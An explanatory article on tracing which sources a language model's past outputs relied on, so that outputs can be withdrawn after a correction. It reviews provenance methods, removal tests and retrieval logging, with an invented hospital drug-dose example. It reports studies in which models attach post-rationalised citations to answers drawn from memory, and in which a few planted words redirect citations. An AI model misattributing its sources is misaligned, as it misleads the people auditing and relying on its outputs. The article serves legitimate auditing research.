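# Tracing and withdrawing a model's outputs after the model is corrected

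## Why does correcting a model leave its earlier outputs uncorrected?

Organisations use large language models to answer questions, summarise files, score applications and draft documents. Some of these outputs turn out to rest on an error, such as a source that its publisher later withdraws, a wrong note left in the system or a fault in the training data. When the operator corrects the model, the earlier outputs remain unchanged in the reports, records and other systems where people and programs put them. Somebody has to find the outputs that rested on the error and withdraw them.

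An output here is one specific answer, summary, score or document that a deployed model produced at a known time. Its content can come from the model's weights or from its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. What a model can state from its weights alone is its parametric memory. The context is all the text in the model's input when it answers. *LMLineage* (2026), which presents a system for tracking where the text of AI agents comes from, lists system prompts, user turns, retrieved documents, tool results and persistent memory as the typical contents of a deployed agent's context.

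A model computes each token's probability from its weights and context together. A drug dose in an answer may therefore come from a retrieved page, from training or from both, and the sentence looks the same in every case. According to *LMLineage*, when an agent misbehaves, its operators cannot tell which input sentences caused which output sentences.

### Three kinds of correction

A correction is any change meant to stop a deployed model from repeating an error. It can be made to the model's sources, context or weights.

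In a system that uses retrieval augmentation, software searches an external index before the model answers and adds the documents it finds to the model's input. Operators correct such a system by deleting or replacing the faulty document, so that later searches no longer return it. In-context correction leaves the weights unchanged and adds text to the input. This text may be a user's remark that the last answer was wrong, a standing instruction, or a note that the system stores and shows the model again in later sessions. Full retraining is the most expensive of the three methods. Engineers correct the training data and train a new set of weights on it, usually from scratch.

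All three corrections affect only later answers. An output is stored text, produced by one run from the weights and input at the time. A cleaned index changes what later runs receive, a standing instruction applies from the next question onward, and new weights take effect with the first run that uses them. Stored text doesn't update automatically, as a spreadsheet cell does when a cell it refers to is corrected. If a doctor pasted a dose from the model's output into a discharge letter in March, that dose is still in the letter in June, even if the model has since been corrected.

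Future answers may also remain uncorrected. *MemShift* (2026) tests personal-memory systems, which keep notes that a model has derived from source records. After the sources changed, one system, Mem0, logged no updates or deletions, so its old notes remained available for later answers. Model weights also reflect retractions poorly. In tests reported in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), models recognised only 12 to 18% of a set of high-profile retracted articles as retracted, although they almost never called a sound article retracted (0.1%). *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which the open model OLMO-3-7B-Instruct answers confidently without properly accounting for later revisions or retractions. Deleting a document from an index therefore does not remove what the model learned from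 it in training.

In this invented example, a hospital runs a drug-information assistant for its doctors and pharmacists. The assistant searches an index of clinical guidelines, follows a standing instruction from the hospital pharmacy, and uses a model whose training data included public medical text. It gives 10,000 answers in 90 days. Then the publisher of guideline A withdraws it because it contains a dose limit that is too high. The hospital deletes guideline A from the index that afternoon, after which the assistant retrieves other guidelines. The 10,000 earlier answers are still in patient notes, discharge letters and emails. Some of them relied on guideline A, but nothing in the corrected system shows which.

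### Tracing back and tracing forward

A pharmacist who doubts one answer wants to know what evidence led the assistant to give it. The hospital's safety officer starts with guideline A and wants to find every answer that used it. Database researchers have long separated these two tasks. *Smoke* (2018) describes a database engine that tracks individual records. It defines a backward query as one that returns the input records behind a given set of outputs, and a forward query as one that returns the outputs that depend on a given set of inputs. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) defines the same pair for single records in a data pipeline. For AI systems, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes tracing backward from a defect to its origin and forward from a compromised input to every affected deployment. Its example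 of forward tracing is the image dataset LAION-5B. After a discovery about the dataset's contents, a Stanford report recommended that developers deprecate the models trained on it and, where feasible, stop distributing them. Following that recommendation required knowing which models had been trained on the dataset.

Withdrawing outputs requires tracing forward, from a source to the answers that relied on it. If the hospital had a complete and correct list of the evidence behind each of its 10,000 answers, it could in principle search those lists for guideline A without any further tracing. The difficulty is making the lists complete. An omission that would leave one answer only partly explained in a backward trace would cause a forward trace to miss that answer, leaving a wrong dose in a patient's notes with nobody looking for it.

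*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) has two relevant measures. Coverage is the share of statements that have at least one valid source, and recall is the share of all qualifying sources that the list contains. Coverage is enough for a reader who wants to check an answer, since one good source will do. Withdrawal depends on recall, because a search for guideline A misses an answer that lists guideline B and omits A, even though that answer has full coverage.

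### What it means for an output to depend on a source

The discussion so far has used phrases such as "rested on" and "used" without defining them. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) gives a workable first definition for database queries, in which a part of the output depends on a part of the input if changing the input part may change the output part. With language models, though, people use "evidence" for two different relations to an output, and only one of them is dependence.

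Worledge and colleagues named two kinds of evidence for an output, corroborative and contributive. Corroborative evidence contains the output's statement or implies it. It does not depend on which model wrote the output, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence from a different model. Contributive evidence helped to cause the output. Worledge and colleagues defined it only for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to sources in the model's input.

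The source that caused an answer is not always one that supports it. Suppose guideline A gives a weekly dose and the assistant reports it as a daily one. Guideline A caused the answer, but no source supports it, so a search for documents that agree with the answer would find nothing. The assistant may also give a dose from parametric memory and then cite a guideline that happens to agree, which researchers call a post-rationalised citation. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) observes that a citation implies both that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it. In the paper's measurements, the second claim was false for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the statements that could be tested, depending on the model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents that use tools and stored memories, where a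 false memory can cause an action without supporting it.

Tracing has to recover the evidential link, which is the contributive relation between an output and the evidence that led the model to produce it. Agreement between an output and a source is still useful for finding errors. If guideline A's dose limit is wrong, an answer that states the same limit from memory is also wrong, whatever caused it, and a text search for the figure will help find it. But the search will miss an answer that gives a misread dose, a recommendation calculated from the limit, and a summary based on the guideline that doesn't repeat any number.

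### The counterfactual test

The usual test for a contributive source is to remove it, rerun the same model with the question and all other documents unchanged, and compare the outputs. On Worledge and colleagues' stricter reading, the source contributed only if the claim changes, not just the wording. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the output without the source is "3,475,000 meters", the claim is the same, so the source did not contribute. If it is "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim has changed, so the source did.

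Comparing two finished answers wastes information, because behind each answer lies a whole set of probabilities. A finer measure compares the probabilities themselves. Write $P(y)$ for the probability that the model gives output $y$ with the source in its input, and $Q(y)$ for the probability that it gives the same output without the source. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

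The divergence is the average, over all possible outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, with each output weighted by its probability when the source is present. It is zero when the source changes no probability, and it grows as the source leads the model towards outputs that would otherwise have been unlikely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) adopt this divergence as the target for measuring a document's influence in *ProvenAI*, a framework for auditing the sources of generated answers.

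Suppose the assistant has only two possible answers, "40 mg" and "20 mg", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 when guideline A is in the input. If removing the guideline changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.2)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.8)$, about 1.15 nats, and the most likely answer becomes "20 mg". If removing it changes them only to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23 nats, and the most likely answer is still "40 mg". Someone who compared only the most likely answers with and without the guideline would conclude that it had played no part, although it had raised the probability of "40 mg" from 0.6 to 0.9.

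The test on finished answers is therefore reliable in one direction at most. Faizan and Alharthi consider a model that always writes its most likely token and is fairly sure of each one. They prove that if removing a document changes the answer, the divergence at the first differing token must exceed a positive bound, which approaches half a nat as the model nears certainty. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the document had no effect. When the software instead picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, even a changed answer may be due to chance.

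The hospital cares about the response the model actually wrote. For that response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the drop in log-probability when sources are removed. For "40 mg" in the first example, the drop is $\ln(0.9/0.2)$, about 1.5. The KL divergence is this drop averaged over all possible responses.

Both measures need access to the model's probabilities, which many operators lack. Faizan and Alharthi lacked it too, so they compared the wording and citations of regenerated answers instead. They left the removal test out of their full run of 7,405 questions because, with ten documents per question, it needs about eleven model runs instead of one.

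### Two sources, each sufficient alone

Leave-one-out testing, which removes one source at a time, has a more serious flaw than the amount of computation it needs. Suppose guidelines A and B are both in the input and state the same dose limit, and either is enough for the assistant to answer "40 mg". Assume for now that the model learned nothing about the drug in training.

| Guidelines left in the input | Probability of "40 mg" | KL divergence from the full input |
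|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0 |
| neither | 0.2 | 1.15 nats |

The answer loses its support only when guidelines A and B are both removed. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out testing attributes the answer to neither, and a naive reader would conclude that it had no source. The finer measure doesn't help, because the divergence is zero for each single removal.

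Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect in long reports, where the value in a chart often reappears in the text or in a summary. They gave four models six-page inputs that stated a fact more than once, then masked either the place the benchmark listed as the evidence or every place that stated the fact. Of the answers that were correct with nothing masked, 41 to 56% stayed correct under the first mask but not under the second. These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the samples are small (25 to 32 correct answers per model) and every input contained a copy by design. Counts of the copies are more informative about ordinary use. In the main test sample, 19.5% of questions had a full second statement of a needed fact outside the listed evidence. In a larger pooled sample, 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports did. Clinical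 guidelines that restate one another's dose tables may well resemble the financial reports, though nobody in these works has counted them.

Removing sources in random combinations works better than removing them one at a time. The ContextCite method does this, then fits a score to each source, assuming that the sources' effects add up. For guidelines A and B, such a fit splits the credit evenly, so guideline A now gets some credit. Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern in practice. Where copies existed, the listed passage received about a third of the score it would have had alone. But a sum of scores cannot express "either one is enough", so the fitted scores wrongly predict that removing only guideline A weakens the answer. Also, no pattern of removals can show which of two interchangeable passages the model actually used.

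### Support sets and the survival rule

What the hospital needs is a record of alternatives. A support set is a group of source statements that is enough, on its own, to produce a given output, and an output may have several. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, uses them to clean up knowledge graphs, networks of facts that AI agents build from documents, after somebody retracts a source. If an output has support sets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ and $D$ is the set of deleted statements, then

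$$\text{the output survives } D \iff S_i\cap D=\varnothing \text{ for at least one } i.$$

At least one support set must contain nothing deleted. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (2012) gives a close precedent from the database literature. In its car-sales example, a dealer's bid does not depend on a particular car, because the bid remains after the system deletes the car and everything that required it.

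The answer "40 mg" has two support sets, {A} and {B}, so it still has support if guideline A is withdrawn and loses it only if guideline B is withdrawn too. The rule also handles sources that support an answer only in combination. For example, the assistant might recommend a reduced dose for a patient with weak kidneys based on either guideline A's limit combined with a kidney-function table C, or guideline B, which gives the reduced dose directly. The support sets are then {A, C} and {B}. Withdrawing table C breaks the first set but leaves the second, so the recommendation stands unless guideline B is withdrawn as well.

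Two conditions are easy to overlook. First, $D$ has to accumulate across withdrawals. Suppose one publisher withdraws guideline A in June and another withdraws guideline B in September. If the hospital checks each withdrawal against its original records as if it were the only one, the answer passes both times and stays in the notes with no support left. Second, the alternatives have to be independent. If the committee behind guideline B copied its dose limit from guideline A, both contain the error, and the hospital has to delete the limit wherever it appears. If it deleted only guideline A, every answer that quotes the limit from guideline B would still pass.

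The rule is simple set arithmetic, but the support sets are hard to get because a language model doesn't automatically produce them when it answers. Choudhary has the model write down each item's support set when it creates the item, and then has to check whether the sets are true.

### What the model would still say and what the sources support

Choudhary explains the check with a classroom example. A student writes that wolves live in Duisburg and cites two books, either of which would prove it. The library removes book A because it was fabricated. The teacher then gives the student only book B and has the student rewrite the passage on five different days. If all five versions include the claim about wolves, the original sentence may stay.

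A model may remember an answer from training, so Choudhary separates two properties. An output is live if the model that produced it would still produce it from the surviving evidence, and grounded if the surviving sources support it. The two would mostly agree for a model with no relevant knowledge of its own, but they can differ when the answer is stored in the model's weights. If the model can state the dose without any source, the empty set is enough to produce the answer and so counts as a support set. The empty set contains nothing deleted, whatever $D$ is, so the answer formally survives every possible withdrawal even though no document supports it. For grounding, only support sets made of actual sources should count.

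Memory distorts the removal test in the same way. If the model in the table of guidelines A and B had also learned the limit in training, the probability of "40 mg" might stay at 0.9, and the divergence at zero, with neither guideline in the input. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this with four methods for scoring how much each passage in the input contributed. They compared the ranking of the passages before and after training the model further on documents that overlapped with them. On LLaMA 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Further training can disturb a ranking for other reasons, so memory may not account for all of the gap. Still, a low score may mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned what it says.

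Choudhary found this problem in a graph built from 300 cancer-research abstracts, 61 of them retracted. Some items in the graph were judgements that two names mean the same thing. The standard check gave the model its earlier judgement and the surviving evidence, and asked whether it would still make that judgement. When Choudhary hid the earlier judgement and asked an open question instead, the model reproduced more of its old conclusions, although Choudhary had expected fewer. With the open question, the share of judgements that had lost all their recorded support but that the model still made rose from 10.5% to 26.3% after the retractions, and from 3.8% to 22.2% in a second deletion test. Choudhary attributes this to the model answering from how the names looked and what it already knew. The groups were small, at 21 and 29 judgements, and nobody has yet had people compare the items with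 the surviving sources, which is the only direct test of grounding.

Which property matters depends on why the source had to be removed. Choudhary considers liveness the right notion for keeping a knowledge graph in the state it would have had without the retracted paper, and grounding the right one for meeting a legal duty to erase someone's data. The hospital also needs grounding. Its assistant may have learned guideline A's limit from public medical text before anyone added the guideline to the index. If the safety officer deletes the guideline and asks the assistant the old questions again, it may well repeat the withdrawn dose from its training, and she would wrongly count those answers as safe to keep.

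## Does retrieval augmentation show which source an answer rested on?

Retrieval augmentation gives the hospital a good starting point for tracing, because ordinary software handles every passage before the model reads it. For each of the 10,000 answers, that software can record which passages went into the model's input. It can't record which of them the model used. The model adds citations, but in experiments models have cited passages that played no part in the answer and have sometimes left out passages that did.

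### What each step of the pipeline can log

Before a doctor asks a question, software cuts each guideline into short passages and stores them in an index. Many systems also store an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers close to the lists for passages with similar meaning. Other systems search by matching words.

| Step | What happens | What the software can log |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The system turns the question into a search, sometimes after rewording it | The question, the search text and the time |
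| Index | The search engine compares the search text with the stored passages | The version of the index and of each passage in it |
| Ranked passages | The engine returns the best matches in order | Passage identifiers, scores and ranks, including near misses |
| Prompt | Software puts the top passages into the model's input, with the question and any standing instructions | The full text of the input as sent |
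| Answer | The model writes its response | The raw text, the model version and settings, and token probabilities if the model exposes them |
| Citation | The model, or a separate program, attaches source numbers | The passage behind each number, and what attached it |

The prompt matters most for tracing, because the earlier lists can differ from what the model received. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) used a typical setup in which a word-matching search fetched 30 passages of about 100 tokens each, a second program re-ranked them, and only the top five went to the model. A log of the search results would have listed 25 passages that the model never saw. The ProvenAI pipeline of Faizan and Alharthi passes ten documents to the model but limits each to 900 characters. If a guideline's dose limit is on page 12, a log entry with the guideline's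 title doesn't show that the model received the limit.

ProvenAI also keeps a fuller log. For each answer, it saves a report with the retrieved documents. It keeps the model's raw text beside the cleaned-up version because its software repairs badly formatted citations. It can also route document requests through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between AI applications and outside data, and store each request and result under a fixed identifier. For every claim, Faizan and Alharthi want a record of the documents retrieved, the documents cited, an estimate of each document's influence, and the method used to make that estimate.

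The log of the citation step needs the most caution. Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources that fit it, so, as Wallat and colleagues point out, the citations cannot reflect how the model reached the answer. Other systems have the model cite as it writes, so the citations could reflect how it reached the answer. Cohere's Command R+, the model they tested, predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite, then writes the answer once without citations and once with them. An operator can log those predictions too, but they are also model output and need the same checking.

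### Retrieved, cited, supporting and influential documents

A document can relate to an answer in four ways. It is retrieved if it is in the model's input, cited if it is named in the answer, supporting if it agrees with the answer (corroborative evidence), and influential if it helped cause the answer (contributive evidence).

Suppose a doctor asks about a patient with weak kidneys, and the assistant receives guidelines A and B, kidney table C and a patient leaflet D. It works out a dose of 20 mg from guideline A's limit and table C, then cites guideline B, which happens to give the same figure. The retrieved set is {A, B, C, D}, the cited set is {B}, the supporting set includes B, and the influential set is {A, C}. The safety officer will miss this answer if she searches the citations for guideline A, but she will find it if she searches the logged prompts.

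The logged prompts therefore let her rule out any answer whose input contained no text from guideline A, since the answer can't have drawn on the guideline through its input. But if guideline A was in the input for 1,500 answers and influenced 600 of them, searching the prompts returns all 600 along with 900 that she could have left alone. The search also misses answers whose input contained guideline A's content under another name, for example in a summary from an earlier run.

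Systems built from several cooperating models create many texts that rely on sources they don't cite. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines citation mistakes in research systems where "researcher" models write notes and an "orchestrator" model combines them into a report. In one case, the orchestrator paraphrased a note that cited a 1992 Berkshire shareholder letter and dropped the citation. In another, a researcher wrote that a PwC investment equalled 0.5% of annual fee income and cited a source that didn't contain the figure. The figure had come from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article, neither of which the researcher cited. A language model made these diagnoses, so they may contain errors, but a search of the final reports for the shareholder letter or the LinkedIn post would have found neither.

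ProvenAI compares which documents an answer cites with which ones influenced it. Its removal test scores each document by how much the answer's wording and citations change without it. It labels a cited document "used" if the score is high and "hallucinated citation" if it is low. It labels an uncited document "uncited influential" if the score is high and "low influence" if it is low. Faizan and Alharthi call the disagreement between citation and influence the citation-influence gap.

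The evidence for the gap is one worked example. Asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents the benchmark lists as evidence. The removal test labelled one of these as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. It also labelled seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

These labels are weaker evidence than they sound. The cut-off between high and low is normally the median of the example's own scores, so the method marks about half the documents or more as influential whatever the scores are. The ten documents in this example averaged 0.97 on a scale that ends at 1, so even the two labelled "low" must have scored at least about 0.65. Removing almost any document changed almost all of the text, but this may be more because a small model (3 billion parameters) reworded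 its answer than because the answer depended on that document. The full run measured only correctness (53.5%) and agreement between the cited titles and the benchmark's list (71.6%), so it doesn't show how often a citation check and a removal test disagree. This example does show that they can disagree even when the citation check is perfect.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), claims a general proof that diagnosing a retrieval pipeline with several stages requires at least as many independent measures as there are stages, so no single score is enough. A practical log should keep the four sets in separate fields, whatever the scope of that proof.

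### Answers from memory with citations attached

Abbas and colleagues measured how often a model's answer does not depend on the passages in its input. They took a question, five retrieved passages and the model's answer, and picked a value, such as a year, that appeared in both the passages and the answer. They replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. If the new answer contained the false value, they labelled the claim contextual. If it contained the original value, which was no longer in the input, they attributed the claim to the model's parametric memory.

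When the release year of the first iPhone was changed to 1967 in the passages, the model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, so that claim is contextual. When the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* was changed from 1977 to 1952, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages.

They ran 800 questions on each of six open models, five from the Qwen2.5 family and one from the Llama family.

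| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claims answered from memory | 95% interval | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 0.6–2.6% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 4.5–9.3% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0 | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 6.1–11.2% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 10.4–16.9% | 50 of 56 |
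| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 12.6–19.4% | 66 of 70 |

The last column matters most for tracing. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. The presence of a citation therefore doesn't indicate whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. At a distance of two to five years, the rate was 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. At 120 to 200 years, the rates were 16.3% and 17.6%. A model that rejects an absurd date is behaving sensibly, and Abbas and colleagues concede that they are really measuring resistance to contradicting evidence. An early version of their method also mistakenly changed the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the heading "2016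 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Three people judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's cases without knowing the automatic labels, and their majority agreed with the labels 82.8% of the time. Most of the disagreements came from answers that included both the planted value and an objection to it, as about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's records did. For example, given a false date of 2029 for the last season of a television series, the model reported 2029 and added that the dates seemed unusually high. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as contextual. Without them, the model's rate of contextual answers would be 20.0%.

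The test makes the passage conflict with the model's memory, which rarely happens in the hospital's normal traffic. Usually the guideline and the model's training agree, and either could have produced the dose. Abbas and colleagues checked this by asking Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without passages. It gave the original value for 220 of 425 claims, yet for 191 of those 220 it had followed the edited passage when given one. So a low rate in the table means that the model usually followed the passage when the passage and its memory disagreed, not that it had nothing in memory.

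A claim the model makes from memory can mislead the safety officer in two ways. If the claim cites guideline A, her search returns an answer that didn't depend on the guideline's passage, and she loses some time reviewing it. The model may also repeat the withdrawn dose from its training while citing guideline B. If guideline A was never in the input, she can't find that answer through the citations or the logged prompts, and might find it only by searching for the dose itself.

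### Citations that follow the wording

Other experiments tested why a model cites one passage rather than another. Wallat and colleagues took phrases of about two to four words from Command R+'s answers and appended them to other passages that gave no evidence for the claim. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time if that passage came from the search results and the model had judged it relevant but never cited it. The figure was 55% for passages it had cited for something else and 12% for random ones. These results made post-rationalised citation a subject of study, and "up to 57%" became the headline figure. However, the experiments had no control run to measure how often the model would have cited those passages without the phrase.

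Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with that control. They asked Qwen2.5-7B questions from four datasets, copied four consecutive words from a cited sentence in its answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead of the Ledger article, which was still in the input.

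To find the effect of the planted words, they subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage without them:

$$\text{attributable rate}=P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{words planted})-P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{no words planted}).$$

In the main test, the second term is zero by design, because deleting the added words restores the original input exactly. A model that always picks its most likely token then gives its original answer, which did not cite that passage for the claim. The attributable rates were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses general web text and the others use Wikipedia, so the rate on one collection is weak evidence of the rate on another.

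Khan and Bhuyan also planted words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer in 79 to 90% of cases. This rate is not alarming, because the control's rate was 100%, since the researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited.

The control probably doesn't explain why Khan and Bhuyan's rates are so far below Wallat and colleagues' 57%, because subtracting it doesn't change the rate in the comparable test. The two studies used different models and citation formats. Wallat and colleagues also counted only the cases in which the old statement reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case.

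Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages may be following its instructions when it cites the cartoon passage, since that passage now contains the words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. A moved citation also doesn't prove that the original one was false, since the model may well have read the Ledger article. The experiment shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation while the answer stays the same. If a hospital newsletter quotes a sentence from guideline A, an answer that rested on the guideline might cite the newsletter.

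Training models to answer correctly did not clearly improve their citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with a reward when the final answer matched a reference. Two of them, Search-R1 and ReSearch, showed no clear difference from the original model on any dataset. The third, R-Search, was 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth and showed no significant difference elsewhere. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed smaller improvements. It also gave every model the same five passages and switched off the agents' own searching, so it does not show how they cite when they choose their own sources. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the rewards did not depend on whether a citation named the passage the model used.

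### What happens inside the model when it cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that decide whether to cite. They used activation patching, which copies intermediate results from one run of a model into another. They ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question. One run had a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other had an irrelevant document of the same shape. After the answer, the model either opens a citation bracket or ends the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured how strongly it preferred the bracket, swapped the intermediate results of one component at a time between the runs, and measured again. With $L$ for the strength of the preference, the score for a component is

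$$\text{score}=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{irrelevant}}}{L_{\text{relevant}}-L_{\text{irrelevant}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that this component alone restores the whole preference for citing, and 0 means that it restores none.

Much of the decision to cite the document came from matching names. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and the result passed to "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the intermediate result at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question's text was the same in both runs. Many later components also contributed. Disrupting one of them could remove over 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could produce it alone.

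Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on its citations. They had expected it to be central, as it would be if the model cited a document because the answer came from there. They could also change the citations almost independently of the answers. Amplifying the components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct.

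This suggests that the model produces citations in parallel with answering and relies partly on shortcuts to do so, which would explain why a few copied words can change which source it cites. The evidence comes from one model and mostly from inputs with a single document. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not say how far the two processes overlap.

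### Measuring influence by removing passages

If citations are unreliable, the operator can measure influence afterwards. The standard tool is ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which needs the original input, the original response and a model that exposes its probabilities. It divides the input into $d$ sources, usually sentences. For each random combination that it leaves out, it records the probability $f(v)$ that the model would give the original response, where $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is still present and 0 if not. Then it fits

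$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i v_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This suits the common case where only a few sentences matter, and it is why the method needs few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences, while removing each sentence separately would take 98 runs. The operator can also score one statement in the response, such as the dose, instead of the whole text.

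A plain fit gives each of the two interchangeable guidelines in the earlier table a weight of 1.79. It predicts a probability of about 0.79 for "40 mg" without guideline A, but the actual probability stays at 0.9.

In tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one summarisation dataset, ContextCite found influential sentences better than attention weights, gradients or text similarity did. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a malicious instruction in the input, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The hospital would need 48,000 runs to check the 1,500 answers that had guideline A in their input, at 32 runs per answer. This is practical because each run scores an existing response instead of writing a new one.

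ContextCite is worse at telling whether a claim came from the input at all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected it to find no influential source for a claim from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using labels from their substitution test. They scored methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random memory claim as more suspect than a random contextual one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite scored 0.507, with an interval of 0.413 to 0.605. The test included only 35 claims from memory, but it gave no sign that ContextCite can identify them.

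They compared ten other measures on all six models, mostly in their own versions of published methods.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed value itself (two methods) | 0.79 |
| The same change averaged over the whole sentence (two methods) | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| The effect of removing single passages or keeping them alone (four methods) | 0.59 to 0.67 |
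| Whether a passage supports the claim, or which value the model prefers (two methods) | 0.51 and 0.46 |

Removal does poorly here because taking out a passage weakens every value the model might have given, and because of the problems with duplicates and memory described earlier. A high score still shows that a passage contributed to the answer, but not that the claim originated there.

The best methods need a second run without the passages. Probabilities from the original run were no better than chance at separating remembered claims from read ones on five of the six models, and the sixth had only six memory claims. Once the passage is in the input, a remembered date and one read from the passage produce much the same probabilities. An operator who logs token probabilities at the time of the answer therefore still has to run the model again.

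Citations are usually audited by checking whether the cited passage supports the claim, but this check failed. Abbas and colleagues used an entailment checker, a small model that estimates whether one text follows from another. It averaged 0.51, and three other checkers did little better. They suggest that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. That is convincing for ordinary use, but it doesn't quite fit their experiment, where the edited passages contradicted the remembered value. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained that value in 0 of 35 cases, yet the checker rated these claims as better supported than claims taken from the context. So in the experiment, the checkers missed a changed number. A better checker would notice the change, but it still wouldn't help in normal traffic, where the cited guideline does contain the remembered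 dose.

Even the best signal is hard to act on. Suppose missing a memory claim is $c$ times as harmful as a false alarm. Flagging claims is then worthwhile only if the share of correct flags is above $1/(1+c)$. If the two errors are equally harmful, more than half the flags must be correct, and the best result was 0.45. If a miss is three times as harmful, flagging reduced the combined harm from misses and false alarms by amounts ranging from zero for three of the models to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B. A hospital might set $c$ much higher for drug doses, and could then accept many false alarms.

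### Do larger models cite more faithfully?

Most of these experiments used models with 15 billion parameters or fewer, the exception being Command R+, with 104 billion. In the Qwen family, the share of claims from memory rose with model size. But the Llama model had a higher share than a Qwen model almost twice as large, so size alone can't predict the share for a frontier model.

Studies of leading commercial systems have mostly measured whether citations support the text, which does not show whether the system used the cited page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports figures from an earlier benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research, the lowest rate, and 94% for Claude with search, the highest. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that research agents can cite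 working, relevant links while getting the facts wrong.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) comes closer. It tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on scientific questions and scored how well their answers matched the supplied passages. GPT-5.5 did well on the competition's own measures but scored 0.417 for agreement with its cited passages, against 0.758 for a pipeline built to correct citations. The paper concludes that both models answered mainly from pre-trained knowledge. That may be right, but the score measures how well the passages support the answer, so a model that drew loosely on them would also score low. Guo's thesis also reports that the faithfulness score from RAGAS, the scoring tool, changes about as much when the retrieved passages change as when the answer does, so the low scores may partly reflect the noisy passages the models received.

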